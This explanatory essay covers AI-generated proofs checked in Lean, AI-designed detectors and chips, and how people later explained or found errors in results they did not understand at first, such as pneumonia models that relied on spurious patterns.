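The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that for every number *N* there are two primes larger than *N* that differ by 2. If someone typed "for some *N*" by mistake, the primes 5 and 7 would be enough to prove the statement, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

A person still has to read the formal statement of a theorem, but this is usually far less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 in a 249-page document, each with a formal proof that a machine can re-check. A reader can find out what the machine has confirmed by reading only the formal statements and the definitions they use.

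Experts had already carefully vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) describes how volunteers put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

People can accept a proof because it has been checked, while admitting that they don't follow it. In October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical foundation. A committee of five physicists checked the Lean version, which is about a million lines long, and said they were satisfied that it matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the committee as saying "we do not claim to fully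 understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary mathematical prose.

A formal proof can also differ from the paper that comes with it. In September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. It released the proof both as a paper and as Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the paper and the code did not match. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. But mathematicians who studied the paper because it came with a Lean proof may have been studying an argument that no machine had checked.

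### Long proofs before AI

Mathematicians have accepted proofs that are too long for a person to read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. They showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. Then they used about 1,200 hours of computer time to show that a map with any of these arrangements could not be the smallest. Other mathematicians reduced the list to 633 arrangements in the 1990s, and Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq in 2005.

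A far longer proof concerns Pythagorean triples, such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that you can colour each whole number up to 7,824 red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that you can't do this for the numbers up to 7,825. There are more than 10²³⁰⁰ ways to colour 7,825 numbers. Symmetries and other shortcuts reduced these to just under a trillion cases, which a supercomputer worked through in two days. The proof took up 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it.

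People understand how both of these proofs work, because people designed the method and know why checking the cases settles the question. But they have no explanation for why the answer is four, or 7,825, other than the list of cases, and there may not be one. Alpöge's proof is opaque in another way, since even its author does not yet understand parts of the argument.

### A pattern in knots

In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues used a neural network to find a pattern, which mathematicians then had to explain. A mathematical knot is a closed loop of string, and its *invariants* are quantities that stay the same however one moves the string without cutting it. One invariant, the *signature*, σ, is a whole number calculated from a drawing of the knot. Others come from geometry. For a large class of knots, called hyperbolic,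 the space around the string has a natural curved geometry, and the volume of that space is an invariant. The researchers suspected an undiscovered connection between the two kinds of invariant.

1. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. On knots it had not seen, it was right about 78 per cent of the time, much more often than guessing would be. So some connection existed, but the network did not show what it was.
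2. They measured how strongly the prediction responded to small changes in each input. Three numbers mattered most, and all three described the surface of a tube around the string. A network trained on those three alone did about as well.
3. Two knot theorists, András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, combined the three numbers into one, which they called the *slope*. Imagine a loop drawn once around the tube. Walk away from it at right angles, along the surface, until you return to it. You have now gone the whole length of the knot, and have also gone some way around the tube. The slope counts those turns, including fractions. The signature turned out to be roughly half the slope.
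4. They conjectured that the error in this estimate is limited by the knot's volume. In symbols, there are constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that every hyperbolic knot *K* satisfies

$$|2\sigma(K)-\text{slope}(K)|<c_1\,\text{vol}(K)+c_2$$

5. The conjecture held in several large collections of knots, but it was false. The researchers managed to construct counterexamples from braids of a special form.
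6. They then proved a corrected version, in which *c* is another constant:

$$|2\sigma(K)-\text{slope}(K)|\le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

The new quantity, inj(*K*), is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed path. Halving it makes the permitted error eight times larger, which allows for the counterexamples. It is rarely very small for the knots people usually generate, and this helps to explain why the mistake had not shown up in the data.

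The failed conjecture shows that a test on data, even with millions of examples, is much weaker than a proof. The case was also easy to interpret afterwards because the inputs were all quantities that knot theorists had already defined, so nobody needed a new concept to say which of them mattered. The theorem explains the regularity that the network had picked up, but not everything the network computed.

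### Constructions that people reworked

When an AI system finds a formula or a construction, people can sometimes check it directly and then improve it. Multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of numbers takes 64 multiplications by the textbook method and 49 by Volker Strassen's 1969 method. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48. Anyone can verify its formulas by multiplying them out, but they use complex numbers, which are inconvenient when the tables contain only real numbers. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon transformed the method into one that uses only fractions, though their version still gives no simple reason why 48 multiplications are enough.

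Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that if *n* points are placed on a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*, as the number does for a suitably scaled square grid. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements with more such pairs, about $n^{1+\delta}$ for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI reports that outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. According to TensorFeed, an AI news site, one of the checkers, Will Sawin, also worked out a better bound, with δ = 0.014. Even then, $n^{1+\delta}$ reaches ten times *n* only at about 10⁷¹ points, so the result has no obvious practical use. But Sawin's improvement is better evidence for the result than an announcement that the proof is correct, because someone who can strengthen an argument has probably understood at least part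 of how it works.

The checkers read this proof, so they came to understand it as they checked it. It was a single argument about a famous problem, and leading mathematicians gave it their attention.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's next large release put much more strain on that attention. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's subscription product.

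About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to the repository figure cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, readers had to rely on the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that one wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation.

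Problems turned up almost at once in those 17 manuscripts, which are about 2 per cent of the total. No outside group has checked the whole collection, so the overall error rate is unknown. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the unverified proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Expert opinion of the writing varies widely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that at a journal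 "it would have gone straight into the bin". According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts close to his own field, thought only seven were relevant, and found just one with a Lean proof.

People have rewritten very little of this material so far. The clearest exception is an October paper about the Riemann zeta function that people edited for readability. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the paper claims that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis puts all the relevant zeros at exactly 1/2, so Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis implies that this claim is true. The paper's own argument could still be wrong, and that argument is the part a number theorist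 might want to learn from.

OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the major results. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the independent group of mathematicians that advised the company said the release was the start of a process and that people would need time to understand the work and connect it with what they already know.

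### Does a proof that nobody understands advance mathematics?

Some mathematicians had no doubt that the October release did. Michael Douglas of Harvard called it the start of a new era. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a human who had proved the zeta result would get "an instant Fields Medal", mathematics' best-known prize.

Others thought such releases damaged mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes an open letter in which more than two dozen Fields medallists warned that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics called publishing 700 files at once a show of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medallist, wept when he opened the collection because it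 dealt with 16 problems he had worked on for years.

A checked theorem has some value before anyone understands it. Mathematicians have proved many results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised form is true. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that a correct proof would immediately confirm a large body of such results. Mathematicians could then state those results as fact, without the assumption.

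But number theorists already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and physicists already relied on Yang–Mills theory. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, calls the new proof a very important milestone but doubts it will change how physicists work. When nearly everyone expects a particular answer, they hope to gain more from the method than from the answer. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, made this point in an interview in March, months before Alpöge's announcement. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes him as saying that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require new mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. Pasten similarly told Scientific American that a correct *and understood* proof would complete a dictionary between branches of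 mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". Nobody can use that dictionary until someone works it out from the proof's 17 million lines of Lean.

A proof that nobody understands is worth more when it overturns expectations than when it confirms them. When OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture, mathematicians learned that something they might have relied on was false, and they would have learned this even if the proof had been unreadable.

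In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) takes a position between the two camps. He regards the October results as real progress and dismisses the complaint that mathematicians never asked for them. He also thinks that people who understood the ideas in all 372 families could do many new things with them, some of practical value, which he considers a reason to keep human understanding central to the work. He notes that the alternative is to let AI models understand and apply the ideas as well. Mathematics might then keep producing true and useful theorems while fewer and fewer people could follow it. Whether that counts as success depends on what mathematics is for.

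Tao also worries about incentives. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten it" before the original project has matured. Researchers might then stop sharing promising ideas. This could happen even if every AI proof were easy to understand.

The Riemann proof will be a good test of whether people can come to understand a proof after it has been checked. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo released a draft explanation of its methods within two days, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), and Alpöge hopes to simplify the argument himself. Mathematicians are also examining a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If Masullo's proof is correct, the hypothesis has a proof short enough for one person to read.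 But that proof might use quite different ideas from Claude's, in which case the 17 million lines would be as hard to understand as before.

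## Designs and predictions that worked before they were explained

A proof assistant checks every step of a proof, but no equivalent exists for a new detector, chip or diagnostic test. Engineers and doctors can simulate a design, build it, or try a prediction on new patients. Any of these checks may miss a *false regularity*, a pattern that holds in the simulation or the data but not where people want to rely on it. One reason to look for an explanation afterwards is that it may expose such a pattern.

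### Gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from events such as the collision of two black holes. LIGO, an observatory in the United States, detects them with laser beams that bounce back and forth along two four-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*.

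Physicists spent decades designing LIGO's arrangement of lasers and mirrors. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a program called Urania to look for better ones. Ten optical parts alone allow more than 100 million arrangements, and a program can't move gradually from one to another because it can't add half a mirror. The researchers therefore used a template, a grid of cells that each contain a beam splitter surrounded by mirrors. A fully transparent mirror has no effect, so the program can add or remove parts by gradually changing numbers. A grid of five by five cells has up to 463 of these numbers.

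1. Urania starts with a pool of thousands of designs, many of them random settings of the template.
2. It runs about 1,000 searches at once. Each search picks a design from the pool, favouring the better ones, changes it slightly at random, and then improves it until no small change helps. If the result is better than the original, it takes the original's place.
3. Meanwhile, other programs remove parts that make no difference to the sensitivity and add the simpler designs to the pool.

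This took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. The researchers compared the results with Voyager, a planned successor to the current detectors. They first tuned Voyager's settings for each target, so any remaining advantage had to come from a new arrangement. The table gives the largest predicted gains in sensitivity.

| Target | Frequencies | Gain over tuned Voyager | Gain over original Voyager |
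|---|---|---|---|
| General purpose | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Early black holes | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

The average gains are smaller, at 1.6 times for supernovae and 4.1 times for neutron stars. But a detector with twice the range covers eight times the volume of space, so the number of observable events grows with the cube of the sensitivity. An average gain of 4.1 would mean about 69 times as many neutron-star events. The research group's later account, Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, gives a volume gain of about 50 times.

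Krenn and colleagues explained in detail how three of the designs work. They report 50 successful designs, although their counts by target add up to 59, so they explained about one in twenty. In the general-purpose design, two 36-watt lasers shine into the arms from the far ends, whereas Voyager would use a single 152-watt laser. The two beams cancel at the output, while the signals from the two arms add up. The light then passes through a three-kilometre filter. The light's push on the mirrors normally adds noise at low frequencies, but it also links the light's brightness to its timing. The filter uses this link to cancel some of the noise.

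Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that if a student had brought him such a design, he would have rejected it as ridiculous. His team needed months to work out what the design did. They concluded that it probably used principles that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had pursued experimentally.

The researchers could also test their explanations. They thought the supernova design amplified its signal by letting light push on two mirrors that weigh only ten grams. So they repeated the simulation with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light can't move, and the signal lost its roughly thousandfold amplification. Researchers get the same kind of evidence when they edit a neural network's internal states.

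A simpler design can perform worse. Krenn and colleagues accepted half the sensitivity in the neutron-star design to make it easier to follow. Because the number of observable events scales with the cube of sensitivity, this leaves an eighth of them.

In 2025, many of the tricks in the other designs were still "completely alien" to the researchers, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events* (2025). But the three explanations already cover part of the other designs, because most of the designs that the researchers examined share the unusual way of feeding light into the arms. The form of a program's output also affects how easily people can understand it. Scientific American reports that Krenn's group needed days or weeks to understand experiments designed by an earlier program, MELVIN, but could understand those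 from its successor, THESEUS, almost immediately. Klimesch (2026), in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, argues that people will need new tools of interpretation to use unconventional detector designs.

All the predicted gains come from simulation, so the check can catch only the errors that the simulator represents. One error came from calculating the sensitivity at too few frequencies, which led Urania to produce designs with very narrow peaks only at those frequencies. The researchers prevented this by using 100 frequencies. The main comparison also left out the noise from heat in the mirror coatings. When the researchers calculated it, they found it unacceptably high in the simplified designs with very short cavities, so they redesigned those with a minimum length of five metres. The general-purpose design still needs better coatings before it can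 deliver its full gain at low frequencies. *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* reports that a few designs could become upgrades to existing detectors after successful testing.

A smaller design from Krenn's group has passed a physical test. A program called PyTheus proposed a way to entangle two particles of light that had never interacted, so that they share a single quantum state. The set-up looked nothing like the standard one, and Krenn was convinced it was wrong. His team found that it used an idea from another area of optics, and a separate mathematical analysis confirmed that it should work. In December 2024 a group led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that it had built the experiment and that it worked. The experiment would very probably have failed if the design had depended on an error in the program's model of optics.

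### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Researchers can also use an explanation to make a new prediction, then test the prediction. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, tried this in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. Goodfire examined Pleiades, a model that the company Prima Mente had trained on human DNA and on the chemical marks called *methylation* that help control genes. Blood contains loose fragments of DNA from dying cells. Prima Mente used Pleiades' embeddings of these fragments to train a classifier to recognise Alzheimer's disease in a group of 81 people, about half of whom had it.

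Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so Goodfire expected the classifier to rely on methylation. The researchers split the model's internal states into simpler components and measured how much each contributed to the diagnosis. Nine components accounted for most of the diagnosis, and all nine closely tracked the length of the fragments. According to Goodfire, no one had systematically studied fragment length in Alzheimer's before.

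They then left Pleiades out and built a simple formula from fragment lengths alone. Seven length measures in each of 354 DNA regions gave 2,478 candidates. They repeatedly resampled the 81 people, kept the 11 candidates that were useful in at least 90 per cent of the samples, and tested the formula on 25 people from another study. The score is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen person without the disease. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

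| What the formula used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated share of DNA from each cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The result supports Goodfire's explanation, because the formula uses nothing from Pleiades except the choice of which kind of measurement to use. But with only 25 people, the data are compatible with a test barely better than guessing. The intervals for fragment length and methylation also overlap widely, so the claim that length generalises better is tentative.

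The second group differed in age, method of diagnosis and probably in how laboratories handled the blood, so a quirk of the first laboratory would be unlikely to produce the same pattern again. But the pattern could still come from a flaw common to both studies. For instance, if patients' samples tended to sit longer before processing, more of their blood cells would have broken down. Goodfire accepts that fragment length may reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease.

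The formula could not recognise Parkinson's disease, where its AUC was 0.51. Goodfire suggests that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But the formula would also fail on a Parkinson's dataset if it had picked up an artefact of how the Alzheimer's samples were collected. Validation in larger groups is under way. Researchers have explained much of what the classifier responds to, but not yet why fragment length should differ in people with Alzheimer's.

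### Chips without an explanation

Kaushik Sengupta's wireless chips were designed, built and shown to work without anyone first explaining why the designs worked. Karahan, Liu and colleagues published the research in *Nature Communications* in December 2024. A neural network predicts how a pattern of metal will carry and radiate signals, and a search program uses these predictions to improve the pattern until it meets a specification. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that this takes hours, while people would need weeks.

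Sengupta told The Engineer that the structures look random but give "previously unachievable performance" when connected to circuits. The group made several of the designs and found that they worked. Measuring the chips is a good check on the neural network, because any error in its predictions should show up as a difference between the predicted and measured signals. But the measurements cover only the conditions tested, and a handful of working chips doesn't show how often the method produces bad ones.

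Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* gives a reason why people can't understand the process: a chip has more possible configurations than the universe has atoms. This explains why nobody can look through them all, but not why a particular layout would be hard to understand. A grid of 17 by 17 squares, each either metal or empty, has about 10⁸⁷ possible patterns, more than the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰ atoms, yet a person can take in any one of them at a glance. Engineers also understand the physics well enough to calculate the currents in a given layout. They lack a short account of which part does what, because the program designs the structure as a whole, whereas people assemble chips from components whose functions they know.

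Engineers may not need to know why a design works as long as they can measure each chip. SciTechDaily reports that Sengupta's group plans to link several structures and eventually design entire wireless chips this way. According to Princeton University, Sengupta now leads a $10 million effort with government and industry to automate the design of wireless chips for uses including self-driving cars and health care. An unexplained failure would matter more in those uses than in a laboratory.

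Thompson had the same problem with his evolved circuit, and he tested how far the circuit could be trusted. It distinguished the two tones with only 32 working cells and no clock, although each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second and the tones repeat far more slowly, one every tenth of a millisecond and the other every millisecond. It worked perfectly over the range of about ten degrees, around 31 °C, that the chip had experienced during evolution. The output for one tone began to flicker when he warmed the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt bulb, and the output for the other flickered when he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip's temperature fell to 23.5 °C.

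When Thompson moved the evolved circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, so it depended on local physical details but still worked. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Thompson's paper doesn't report a test on a second chip, so it isn't evidence for the common claim that the circuit worked only on the chip where it evolved.

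Thompson also had to correct his scoring because his equipment measured the two tones slightly differently, by about 0.7 per cent. Without the correction, a useless circuit that copied its input would have earned a small score, and evolution would have got stuck there. He noticed the problem because he understood the measuring equipment, even though he never fully understood the circuit. He proposed to evolve later circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This would let people trust a circuit in a wider range of conditions without anyone having to explain it.

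### Telling sex from a photograph of the eye

Eye specialists knew of no way to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google reported a neural network that could do it with an AUC of 0.97. They trained it on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested it on two separate groups of 12,026 and 999 people. Nobody needs this test, but it is useful for studying explanations because patients' sex is easy to check and the experts had no theory to read into the result.

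Korot and colleagues confirmed the basic finding in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021). Their network was right 86.5 per cent of the time on photographs from the collection used in training, and 78.6 per cent on a separate set of 252 photographs from an eye hospital. In the hospital set it was right for 85.4 per cent of healthy eyes but only 69.4 per cent of eyes with disease of the fovea, the small pit at the centre of vision. This suggests that the network uses the area around the fovea. A quirk of one camera or clinic is unlikely to explain the network's success in both places, particularly since men and women usually attend the same clinics, though it could explain some of the accuracy in the original collection.

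Other researchers looked for features that people could measure. Yamashita and colleagues (2020) measured the colour of the retina, the shape of the optic disc and the paths of blood vessels in 112 healthy volunteers. A formula based on these features had an AUC of about 0.78. This is well below the other study's 0.97, although the two studies tested different people.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) went further in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They trained a network, studied images of what it responded to, and listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Nine of the 14 held up in a new set of photographs, and five of those held up in another. In men, for example, the blood vessels were longer and had more branches, and the area around the optic disc was darker. The second round was important because anyone who tests 14 ideas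 may find one or two that seem right by chance.

The researchers then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists, who had previously done no better than guessing and did significantly better afterwards. Unlike the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, the ophthalmologists had a description of what to look for. But the study doesn't establish that the five features account for most of the network's accuracy, and none of them obviously explains why disease of the fovea should matter so much. The explanation is therefore useful but partial, and the network probably still relies on something people haven't identified.

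### Explanations that exposed an error

In the 1990s, American researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a standard statistical formula. But one of the readable rules that another program learned from the same data was that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

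Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they received very good treatment. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have removed the treatment that kept them alive. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and the researchers decided it was too risky to use, partly because it might contain other patterns like this one that no readable rule had revealed.

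Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because patients with asthma would again have survived more often, as the network predicted. Testing it at another hospital would probably not have helped either, since doctors there would also have treated asthma patients with special care. The prediction would fail only if doctors acted on it, and testing that on patients would be unethical. To find the problem, the researchers needed an explanation and knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that shows the effect of each factor as a graph, so that doctors can find and correct such errors. On data from 14,199 patients, it was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried.

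Testing in another hospital did catch the error with chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on films from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital. Its AUC was 0.931 on new films from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on films from Indiana University.

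The network could identify which institution a film came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Images of what it responded to included the corners of the film, where technicians place metal markers to show left and right. This information was valuable because 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai films showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. Suppose a program ignored the lungs and simply rated every Mount Sinai film as riskier. About 92 per cent of all films with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only 20 per cent of those without it. The program's AUC would therefore be

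$$\frac{0.92+(1-0.20)}{2}=0.86$$

So a program that had learned nothing about pneumonia could have seemed like a fairly good diagnostic tool. The first test could not reveal this, because the test films had the same markers and the same difference in pneumonia rates as the training films. Testing on the Indiana films revealed a problem, and analysis of the network suggested its cause.

The two errors therefore call for different checks. Testing at a new hospital is a good way to detect reliance on a pattern specific to one place, such as a metal marker, but a poor way to detect reliance on a pattern that medical practice creates everywhere. The same is true of testing on the second group of patients in the Alzheimer's study.

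### Counting the cases nobody reports

These cases show that people can later explain some results they didn't understand at first, and that an explanation sometimes saves them from a serious mistake. The cases can't show how often either happens, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish successes than failures.

Suppose laboratories obtain 100 results that nobody can explain at first, and people eventually explain 20 of them. If researchers publish nine in ten of the explained results but only one in ten of the others, readers will see 18 explained results and 8 unexplained ones. They may conclude that people eventually explain about 69 per cent of such results, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

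The bias could also run the other way, because a headline about a chip that humans can't understand probably attracts more readers than a report that an engineer has worked out what one part of it does. Errors are also hard to count, because a flawed model appears in the literature as a success until somebody notices the flaw. Researchers published the asthma rule because somebody noticed it.

Some projects report how many attempts they made. Delavari and colleagues list all 14 of their ideas, including the nine that failed, and Krenn and colleagues released all their successful detector designs, including those they could not explain. But these numbers apply to only one network and one search program, which researchers chose because they seemed promising. Physicists have also had only a few years to study the detectors and may still explain the remaining designs.

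To estimate how often people eventually explain opaque results, someone would have to list a set of those results before knowing which ones would be explained, then check every one later. The public collection of detector designs would be a good place to start. In ten years, physicists could count how many of the designs they had explained and how many had turned out to depend on a simulator error.
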